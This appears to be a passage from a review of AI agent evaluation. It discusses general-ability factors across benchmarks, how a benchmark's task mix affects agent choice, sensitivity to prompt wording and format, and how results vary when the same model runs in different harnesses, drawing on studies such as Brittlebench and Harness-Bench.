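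Broader sets of tests give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the share was 90%, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks. For people, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%. Models that are good at one thing therefore tend to be good at others, and this tendency is stronger in models than in people.

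Because of this regularity, researchers can give each model a single capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so that researchers can compare old and new models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a public ranking of models, uses this approach. The estimated capabilities rise steadily over time, even though the method does not use release dates.

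### The case for specific strengths

When a general factor explains 75% of the variance, some of the remaining 25% isn't noise. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors each explain more than they would in random data. The paper therefore predicts each model's results from three abilities instead of one, though in some of its tests two abilities or more than three predicted better.

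*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models that also found three abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Another analysis in the same review found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. The two findings may be compatible, because separate abilities can be correlated. In the first analysis, comprehension had correlations of 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. A researcher can describe the overlap between such abilities as general ability and the rest as specific strengths.

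*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a positive correlation between every pair of six benchmarks, but it was only 0.04 for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. This is weak evidence that coding and knowledge are almost independent strengths, because the two benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common, as some pairs did. With five models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89. MMLU-Pro was also not among the five benchmarks behind the 90% result.

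Loadings give a better idea of how much room there is for specific strengths. In the study of 156 models, every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the general factor explains, so a loading of 0.76 would mean 58% is explained and 42% is not. Some of the unexplained variance is measurement error, but a model could still do noticeably better or worse on such a benchmark than its general ability would predict.

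### How both can be true

These percentages describe differences between models, not between tasks, because rescaling every benchmark to the same average removes shared difficulty before the analysis. Even if one factor explained 100% of the variance, every model could still succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. A strong general factor implies only that agents tend to rank in the same order across kinds of work, and each agent's success rate can still vary widely from one kind to another.

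The importance of general ability also depends on which models are compared. Factor analyses usually include both weak and strong models, and the difference between them dominates the results. A client is more likely to choose among a few of the best models.

Suppose that across all models, general ability accounts for 75% of the variance on a benchmark and specific strengths for 25%. On a shortlist of these models, general ability is only a third as spread out, but specific strengths vary as much as before. Because variance scales with the square of the spread, the general part falls to a ninth, from 75% to about 8% of the original variance, while the specific part stays at 25%. General ability then accounts for 25% of the variance within the shortlist, and specific strengths for 75%.

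A client can therefore rely on an overall score to rule out weak models, but much less to choose among the strongest. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the model with more general ability does better on the benchmark in five out of six random pairs drawn from all models, but in only two out of three drawn from the shortlist.

Benchmark averages also hide some of a model's specific strengths, because its unusual successes and failures on single questions largely cancel out. "Variation within agents compared with differences between agents" reports the size of these effects for single tasks.

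The evidence supports a large general ability, but it comes mostly from tests of models without tools. It supports using an overall score as a starting point when nothing is known about an agent's record on the job. When agents have similar overall scores, even a modest record on similar work can be a better guide than a small lead in the ranking.

### When the benchmark has the wrong mix of tasks

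A benchmark scores a system on one mix of tasks, so even an accurate score can mislead an organization with a different mix. Gans (2026) models this problem in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Gans shows that errors cause larger losses in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organization's most common tasks are those the system handles worst.

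If every failure costs the same, the loss is simply the failure rate, and the difference is

loss in use − loss on benchmark = sum over kinds of task of (share in use − share on benchmark) × failure rate

Consider an insurer choosing between two agents. The figures are invented.

| | Summarizing text | Writing code | Reading charts | Success on benchmark | Success at insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
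| Share of benchmark | 40% | 40% | 20% | | |
| Share of insurer's work | 20% | 20% | 60% | | |
| Agent A's success | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76% | 58% |
| Agent B's success | 80% | 70% | 70% | 74% | 72% |

Agent A leads Agent B by two points on the benchmark but trails it by 14 points at the insurer, where A's failure rate rises from 24% to 42%. The formula breaks this 18-point increase into three parts. Having fewer text tasks lowers A's failure rate by 2 points, and having fewer code tasks lowers it by 4. These reductions are small because A does well on both. Having three times as many chart tasks adds 24 points. B does almost as well on charts as on other tasks, so its failure rate rises by only two points.

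The insurer's unusual workload changes which agent is the better choice only because charts are a specific weakness of A. If B succeeded with just 30% of charts, it would score 66% on the benchmark and 48% at the insurer, and A would lead by ten points in both places. Both agents would still do much worse at the insurer than on the benchmark, and the insurer might decide to keep the work with its own staff, but it would have no reason to prefer B.

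Gans's model also applies to decisions about which improvements to fund. Suppose A's developer can raise A's success rate by ten points on either text summaries or chart reading. Better text summaries would add four points to the benchmark score and two to the success rate at the insurer. Better chart reading would add two points to the benchmark score and six at the insurer. A developer who wants to top the public ranking would therefore improve the text summaries, even though the insurer would gain three times as much from better chart reading.

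Gans therefore recommends that providers report success by category of task, so that each organization can weight the categories by its own workload. The organization may first have to audit its work to learn its mix of tasks. A reputation score is based on whatever jobs earlier clients assigned, so, like a benchmark score, it may reflect a different mix from the organization's own.

Choosing the categories is difficult, however. Morris and colleagues point out that one American catalogue of occupations lists 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Telling an agent that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time takes about 1,300 jobs per agent, so separate comparisons for 232 activities would take about 300,000 jobs per agent. Broader categories need fewer jobs but combine tasks on which an agent's success rate may vary widely. In Humanity's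 First Exam, models sometimes solved one question and failed a close variant in the same family, a difference that no practical set of categories would capture. "Scores that depend on the task and the setup" covers ways to predict success on individual tasks instead.

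## How prompt wording and format change results

The close variants in Humanity's First Exam are different questions, but an agent's results can also change when only a question's wording or layout changes. A *prompt* is the text a model receives. The table gives several versions of one prompt for an airline's agent.

| Change | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Request: Cancel my Friday flight to Seattle. Refund: To my card. |
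| Format | REQUEST – Cancel my Friday flight to Seattle. REFUND – To my card. |
| Typos | Request: Cancle my Firday flight to Seatle. Refund: To my crad. |
| Paraphrase | Please call off my flight to Seattle on Friday and return the money to my card. |
| Information removed | Cancel my flight. |
| Information added | Request: Cancel my Friday flight to Seattle, booking K7Q2. Refund: To my card. |

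Changing a request's format, adding typos or paraphrasing it leaves the task the same. A request with few details, such as "Cancel my flight", is a different task because the agent has to find out which flight the customer means and where to send the refund. An agent may fail at it more often because it lacks this information. Including the booking code makes the task easier. Some studies of wording also change the information in the request, which makes their results harder to interpret.

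### Early evidence on format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured how much prompt format alone affected the models of the time. They described a format as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. Changing the separator, capitalizing the label or numbering the options with Roman numerals instead of letters produces a new format with the same meaning.

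Testing every prompt format on every question would take too much computation, so Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that searches for the best and worst formats. It keeps a beta distribution for each format that represents its estimated accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. Promising formats therefore get most of the tests. The tool uses half its testing budget looking for the best format this way, then uses the other half looking for the worst by favouring the lowest draws. The *spread* is the difference in accuracy between the two.

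The largest spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. This often-quoted figure is an extreme. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 points. If the ten accuracies were evenly spaced, two formats picked at random would differ by about 3 points on average. Trying more formats could uncover larger spreads. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

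Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In the log-odds formula, this is an interaction between model and format, and it can mislead anyone who compares models in a single format.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, revised that October) tested newer models on a wider range of changes. It applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families.

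Six of the changes alter words and spacing by adding typos, deleting short common words, splitting or merging words, or inserting extra spaces. Three pad the start and end of the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Three add text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and three paraphrase the question. To check that the questions kept their meaning, the researchers had a language model review 2,400 of the riskiest cases. It found only five in which the change had damaged crucial information, for example by splitting the words in "greater than".

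The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, both averaged over the changes in each group and for the most harmful change. A negative number is an improvement. With unchanged prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 74.0%.

| Group of changes | Claude Opus 4.5, average | Claude Opus 4.5, worst | GPT-5, average | GPT-5, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and spacing | 3.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
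| Padding | −0.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Added text | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to Claude. It scored worst with long runs of extra spaces, and typos lowered its score by 4.3 points. Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so ordinary careless typing would probably do less harm. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by about five points, but the effect varied widely between benchmarks. The 95% interval for the drop from its worst paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

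Smaller models could be far more sensitive to prompt changes. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. Combining changes usually lowered scores further. On one benchmark, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's score by up to about 45 points.

In a separate test of Claude with typos, deleted words and extra spaces, asking it to reason step by step reduced the average drop only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

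A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The effect was often small, since this count includes cases in which two nearly equal models swapped places. The researchers also report rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and, with six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94. When the prompts contained no solved examples, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks, so some changes reordered the models considerably. The comparison did not include Claude or GPT-5, so the 63% figure doesn't show how often wording changes the order of the leading models.

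### Splitting the variance

An average can stay steady across wordings while single answers change, just as it can across repeated runs. To capture this, Romanou and colleagues split the variance in each model's answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

This split is adapted from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, but it uses different wordings of a question instead of repeated answers to it. In this made-up example, 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

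| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right (p) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within questions is the average of the last column, 0.094. The variance between questions is the average squared distance of each question's share from 0.5, which is 0.156. Wording therefore accounts for 37.5% of the variance (0.094 / 0.25), even though the model has the same accuracy in every wording.

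Roughly half of the variance was attributed to prompt wording for most of the open-weight models, and more than 25% for Claude and GPT-5. The share also differed by benchmark. It was more than half on the general-knowledge test MMLU and the science test GPQA, but less on the other four.

These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once. In the example, the model might have a 75% chance of answering question B correctly whatever the wording, and its one failure could be bad luck. Running each version several times would distinguish the effect of wording from chance. Chance could still have affected Claude's answers even though it ran at temperature zero.

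The share also depends on which changes the researchers chose, and harsher changes would raise it. Because the share describes variation within one model, a value of one half doesn't mean that wording matters as much as the choice of model.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with its usual settings. More importantly, most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In a smaller test with open-ended tasks, changes to words and spacing cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on short programming exercises from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model often copied the stray spaces into its code, writing the variable name "number" as "numbe r", so the code no longer ran. An agent that ran its own code would see the error and could fix it. The same kind of change lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems by only 3.2 points, and adding text to those problems raised it by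 almost 12 points.

### Are the answers wrong, or only marked wrong?

A different prompt can change how a model phrases a correct answer. If the grading software accepts only "B" and the model writes "the second option", the software marks a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to prompts reported in earlier work came from this kind of grading.

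One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the labels on the options and the way the prompt asked for an answer. The study compared rigid grading with grading by a language model that had the correct answer and judged whether the response meant the same thing. For multiple-choice questions, rigid grading was based on the probabilities that the tested model assigned to the possible answers, not on a written response.

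When software graded answers by rigid rules, Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, scored from 25% to 90% on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with rigid grading to 0.92 with the judge. Rigid grading can also work well if its rules are good. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

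Although accuracy was stable, some individual answers changed between right and wrong depending on the template. Human graders checked 600 responses from each benchmark, covering 50 questions in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the responses were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result, and on GPQA this share was 48%. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for benchmark averages, but the other 27% would matter to someone with a single question.

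The objection applies less strongly to *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues told the models to reason freely and then put the letter of their answer between two markers. The software read only that letter, so the score didn't depend on probabilities or on how a model phrased its answer. A model that left out the markers was still penalized.

Some of the scores suggest that the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, often gave no answer the software could read. When the prompts included solved examples, padding with quotation marks cut its accuracy to 10.7%. Most of the questions have four or five options, so random guessing would have scored between 20% and 25%. Unreadable responses are the most likely explanation for a score so far below chance.

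The evidence is less clear for Claude. In the main results, typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. In the separate test of step-by-step reasoning, which excluded questions with unreadable answers, the same changes lowered its score by 2.8 points when it didn't reason step by step. Unreadable answers could explain part of the gap, but so could a difference in weighting. The main results weight the six benchmarks equally, while the separate test pools their questions, so larger benchmarks count for more.

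Hua and colleagues didn't test heavy typos or deleted words, so their results don't show that the drops from these changes are artifacts. Their results agree with *Brittlebench* that paraphrasing may have little effect on average accuracy, as it did for Claude. GPT-5's five-point loss from paraphrasing is harder to reconcile with their results. Repeated runs with normal reasoning would help explain it.

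### One faulty template

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models on 200 MMLU questions using four prompt wordings. Average accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score.

Messing also wrote a template that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Models then wrote longer responses, and many were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the template because it changed the required form of the answer. The same experiment could therefore support either conclusion about prompt sensitivity, depending on how the researcher treated one template.

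The 2.7% doesn't contradict the much larger shares in *Brittlebench*, because the two studies divide up different quantities. Romanou and colleagues analysed the variance of single answers, and Messing the variance of an average over many answers. In simplified form, for N questions that each appear in V wordings,

variance of the average = (variance between questions) / N + (variance in the average effect of wordings) / V + (variance in question-specific effects of wording) / (N × V)

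If a wording helps with some questions and hurts with others, its effects largely cancel over many questions. Suppose that differences between questions account for half of the variance of single answers, and question-specific effects of wording account for the other half. With 200 questions, each asked in four wordings, averaging divides the first variance by 200 and the second by 800, so wording accounts for only a fifth of the variance of the average. But adding questions does not reduce the effect of a wording that lowers accuracy on every question.

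A client with one important job should therefore worry more about wording than a researcher who compares benchmark averages.

Using a language model as a judge can also add errors. On multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judges. But when Messing studied a safety benchmark, where judges decided whether responses were acceptable, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and wording for less than 0.5%. Judges are more reliable when they can compare the response with a correct answer.

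### Paraphrased requests to agents

Prompt wording could matter more to an agent than to a model answering a single question, because an early misreading can send the whole run in the wrong direction. But an agent can also look up a misspelled name, ask the customer a question or test its work, which could make wording matter less.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this in their study of 15 models on airline tasks and GAIA. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request and calculated

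prompt robustness = success rate with paraphrases / success rate with original requests

The ratio of an agent's success rate on paraphrased requests to its success rate on the original requests is capped at 1. An agent that succeeds at 60% of the original requests and 54% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9. An agent that does better with paraphrases scores 1, so the measure can show harm from rewording but not benefit.

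Models differed more in how well they handled paraphrased prompts than in how well they handled failed tools or changed data formats, where most scored close to the maximum. With paraphrased prompts, most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline request leads to only a few sensible actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

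Princeton University's *taubench airline* page lists a prompt robustness ratio of 0.872 for GPT-5.2, and its *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists 0.737 for that older model. For the agent with the highest accuracy on GAIA, the university's *Benchmark* page lists robustness scores of 0.99 for failed tools and 0.98 for changed formats. The average of those two scores and prompt robustness is 0.91, which implies a prompt robustness ratio of about 0.76.

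| Agent | Success with original requests | Prompt ratio | Implied success with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, airline | 60.3% | 0.87 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, airline | 42.3% | 0.74 | 31% |
| Most accurate agent, GAIA | 68.5% | about 0.76 | about 52% |

With only 26 airline tasks, chance could produce some of these drops. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency was 0.795 in repeated runs of the original requests. If each version ran once and the results varied by the same amount, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. GPT-5.2's drop of almost 8 points is therefore probably not due to chance alone, at least on these tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku is less consistent, so the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 5 points, and its success rate dropped 11 points.

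The paraphrases also changed more than the wording. By default, GPT-4o imitated the way people type, with abbreviations, fragments and minor typos, and some versions changed how much work the agent had to do. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which gives the agent the answers to two of the steps. If changes like this are common, the ratios could understate the harm from rewording.

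*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found a drop of similar size in simpler tasks. Gupta gave agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, 20 tasks such as booking a meeting or ordering a product. Gemini's agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones (5 and 19 failures, each in 160 runs). The success rate of GPT-4o's agents fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

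Those altered requests contained synonyms, reordered details and paraphrases, but also irrelevant information and corrections partway through the task. A customer who asks for two o'clock and then changes it to three gives the agent more to track. Half of the runs also included simulated tool failures. The results show that messy requests cause more failures, but not how many come from wording alone.

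### Requests as users write them

*RealSWE* (2026) compares coding benchmarks with what developers ask coding agents to do. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro usually begin with a long, carefully written report. In a large collection of real conversations, 88% of requests described the bug or feature with little or no other context, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks.

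The benchmark's creators rewrote 381 tasks to resemble these everyday requests, and success rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. This is the most realistic of the agent studies, but the rewriting removed information as well as changing the wording. For example, if a developer omits the steps that trigger a bug, the agent has to discover them. Missing information could well be the main cause of the drop, since the desktop agents in the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues became more dependable when their instructions spelled out what counted as success.

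The gap between stronger and weaker coding models also narrowed with realistic requests. On the airline tasks, however, paraphrasing widened GPT-5.2's lead over Claude 3.5 Haiku from 18 points to about 21. Neither result suggests that rewording usually reverses the order of agents that are far apart, but it could reverse a small lead. For example, an agent that succeeds at 60% of carefully written requests, with a ratio of 0.87, would fall to about 52% when clients paraphrase, behind an agent that succeeds at 55% in either case.

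There is little evidence on current agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested models no newer than spring 2026 and used one harness for each benchmark. A clean test would give the same agents requests that differed only in format, only in typos or only in phrasing, run each version several times, and compare the differences between versions with the differences between identical runs. None of the three agent studies did this. They also don't cover the instructions that developers build into an agent's harness, which are part of the prompt but which a client usually can't change.

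A reputation score based on past jobs has an advantage over a benchmark score because it already reflects the average effect of real clients' wording, including typos and omissions. The score can still underestimate an agent's success for a client who writes unusually complete requests, and overestimate it for one who gives few details, such as "Cancel my flight."

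## The same model in different harnesses

Moving a model to another harness changes its built-in instructions, its tools and much else at once. For example, the coding harness mini-SWE-agent has a single tool, a command line, and sends the model about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step. Anthropic's Claude Code, also a coding harness, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and sends about 16,600 tokens. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same models in both to see how much these differences matter.

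### Crossed and uncrossed comparisons

Suppose a leaderboard lists a success rate of 60% for model A in harness 1 and 50% for model B in harness 2. At least three situations could produce those results.

| Situation | A in harness 1 | A in harness 2 | B in harness 1 | B in harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model matters | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the harness matters | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
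| Each model suits its own harness | 60% | 45% | 45% | 50% |

A client who already uses harness 2 should choose A if only the model matters, but B if each model suits its own harness. If only the harness matters, the choice makes no difference. The leaderboard has no results for A in harness 2 or B in harness 1, so the client can't tell which of these cases applies.

A *crossed* design runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that the tools an agent may use and its limits on time and computation should also match. They crossed four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark.

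Such comparisons used to be rare. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results on the nine benchmarks they planned to use. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the paper's models in the same harness.

Testing all models in one harness takes less work and gives a fair ranking, but only for that harness. If each model suits its own harness, as in the last row of the table, model A leads by 15 points in harness 1 and trails by 5 in harness 2.

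### Harness-Bench

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from job applicants. Each combination of model, harness and task ran once, giving 19,180 runs. Software checks three to seven parts of each finished task, and the score is the combined weight of the parts that pass. In one example, an agent that cleaned the data correctly but got the report wrong scored 79 out of 100. Breaking a safety rule, for instance by disclosing sensitive data, reduces the score to zero.

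| Model | Average over harnesses | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 64.8 (Codex) | 69.9 (Goose) | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | 64.2 (Nanobot) | 69.6 (Goose) | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 64.5 (Nanobot) | 69.5 (Claude Code) | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 8.5 |
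| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 64.3 (OpenClaw) | 69.5 (Codex) | 5.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | 60.9 (Nanobot) | 68.3 (Codex) | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen, a small open model, which scored 39.2 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, partly because it kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have.

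Averaged over seven harnesses, the eight strongest models score between 65.8 and 70.7, a range of 4.9 points. Each of these models' scores varied by more than that between harnesses. This comparison exaggerates the importance of the harness, though, because averaging cancels out some of the differences between models, while the gaps between harnesses come from single scores.

Comparing the eight strongest models within one harness at a time is fairer. The gap between the best and worst model ranges from 4.8 points in OpenCode to 11.6 in Claude Code and averages 6.7. The gap between the best and worst harness for each of these models averages 6.6 points. On these tasks, the choice of harness therefore matters about as much as the choice among these eight models. The choice of model matters more if the two weaker models are included, since the averages of all ten span 17.9 points.

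Much of the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across harnesses comes from Nanobot, which had the lowest score for five of the eight strongest models. Without it, those five models' gaps shrink from 5.0–8.5 points to 2.6–4.1. The remaining gaps could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±3.5 points for differences between two harnesses, and with that much uncertainty, six equally good harnesses would typically show a gap of about 3 points. The evidence that Nanobot is worse for most strong models is therefore better than the evidence for any ranking of the other six harnesses.

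Some individual combinations still stand out. If there were no interaction between model and harness, Kimi-K3 in Claude Code should score Kimi's average plus whatever Claude Code adds for the average model:

66.0 + (65.9 − 65.0) = 66.9

It scored 60.0, so the interaction is about −7 points. Such figures depend on which other models were tested. GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose has an interaction of +4.6 points, but only +1.9 when Qwen is left out, because Qwen's failures lower Goose's average and make every other model look well suited to it. *EvoX* (2026), which tested six models in each of six harnesses, found a similar dependence. Excluding Claude Sonnet 5 raised one harness by 2.4 points relative to the other five harnesses.

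Average scores include credit for partly finished work. When every part of a task had to pass, agents succeeded in 26% of runs, and the harness could make a larger difference. GLM-5.3 averaged 68.6 in Codex and 70.3 in OpenCode, but it fully completed 22% of tasks in Codex and 36% in OpenCode.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a separate harness for each model improves results. They chose the harnesses using some of the tasks and measured the results on others. Choosing separately raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one good harness for all the models, but average scores were almost unchanged.

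### When the better model depends on the harness

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested newer models on three benchmarks. They ran each of five models in each of four harnesses. They also ran two models in their own companies' harnesses, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. These 22 pairings, each tested on all three benchmarks, make 66 configurations.

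The table shows success rates on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Company's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
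| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.94 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30.16 points in PI. Astra also leads in the other two harnesses used with both models, so a tester who used just one of the four would recommend Claude only if that one was OpenHands.

Each configuration has only one counted run per task. With 63 tasks, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which could easily be chance, but its deficit in PI is 19 tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance. The gap between the models changed by 38 points from one harness to the other, about three times the standard deviation of such a change. The harness therefore almost certainly affects how the two models compare.

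Despite this reversal, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness on Terminal-Bench 4. The models' average scores across the four shared harnesses range from 7% to 54%. DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't score above 10% in any harness, and Astra doesn't score below 49%.

The models are much closer on TUA-Bench, a set of 120 more general tasks on a computer's command line, which allows partial credit.

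| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Company's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 53.6 | 63.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 64.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 | 51.9 | 57.6 | 62.6 | – |

On this benchmark, the models' averages over the four harnesses range only from 57 to 64, and in openJiuwen all five models score within four points of one another. The gap between the best and worst model in one harness is typically 11 points, and the gap between the best and worst harness for one model is typically 9. On Terminal-Bench 4, the gap between models is typically 49 points and the gap between harnesses 15. Harnesses can therefore matter about as much as models on one benchmark and much less on another, even when the models and harnesses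 are the same.

openJiuwen had the highest score of the four shared harnesses for every model on TUA-Bench, but the comparison wasn't quite even. openJiuwen is a kit for building agents, so Li and colleagues assembled a coding agent from its parts. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, they also added a message reporting how much time remained, while they ran the other harnesses almost entirely with their default settings.

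On ALE-CLI, 99 tasks drawn from professional work, the best harness changed again for several models. Only Kimi did best in the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks. It scored 5.6 to 11.1 points higher there than in the next-best harness, and it still scored higher on each benchmark after Li and colleagues removed the three tasks that favoured openJiuwen most.

### Is a company's own harness the best for its model?

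A company can design its harness around its own model and train the model to use it, but the results of Li and colleagues only partly support the idea that the two work best together. The table compares each company's harness with the four shared ones, using the company's own model. Positive numbers mean the company's harness did better.

| Benchmark | Claude Code against best rival | Claude Code against rivals' average | Codex against best rival | Codex against rivals' average |
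|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | +3.5 | +7.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| ALE-CLI | +1.1 | +4.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | −7.9 | +8.3 | −4.8 | +1.6 |

Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two benchmarks, and Codex was never Astra's best. Comparing one harness with the best of four is a harsh test, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points higher than its average rival, and Codex scored about the same as its own. Claude Code would have been a good choice for a client who used Claude and couldn't test several harnesses, though not always the best one.

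Other studies don't show a clear advantage for a developer's own harness either. In Harness-Bench, Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven harnesses for each of the three OpenAI models. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36 or 37 in each of three passes with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode, an open-source harness. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

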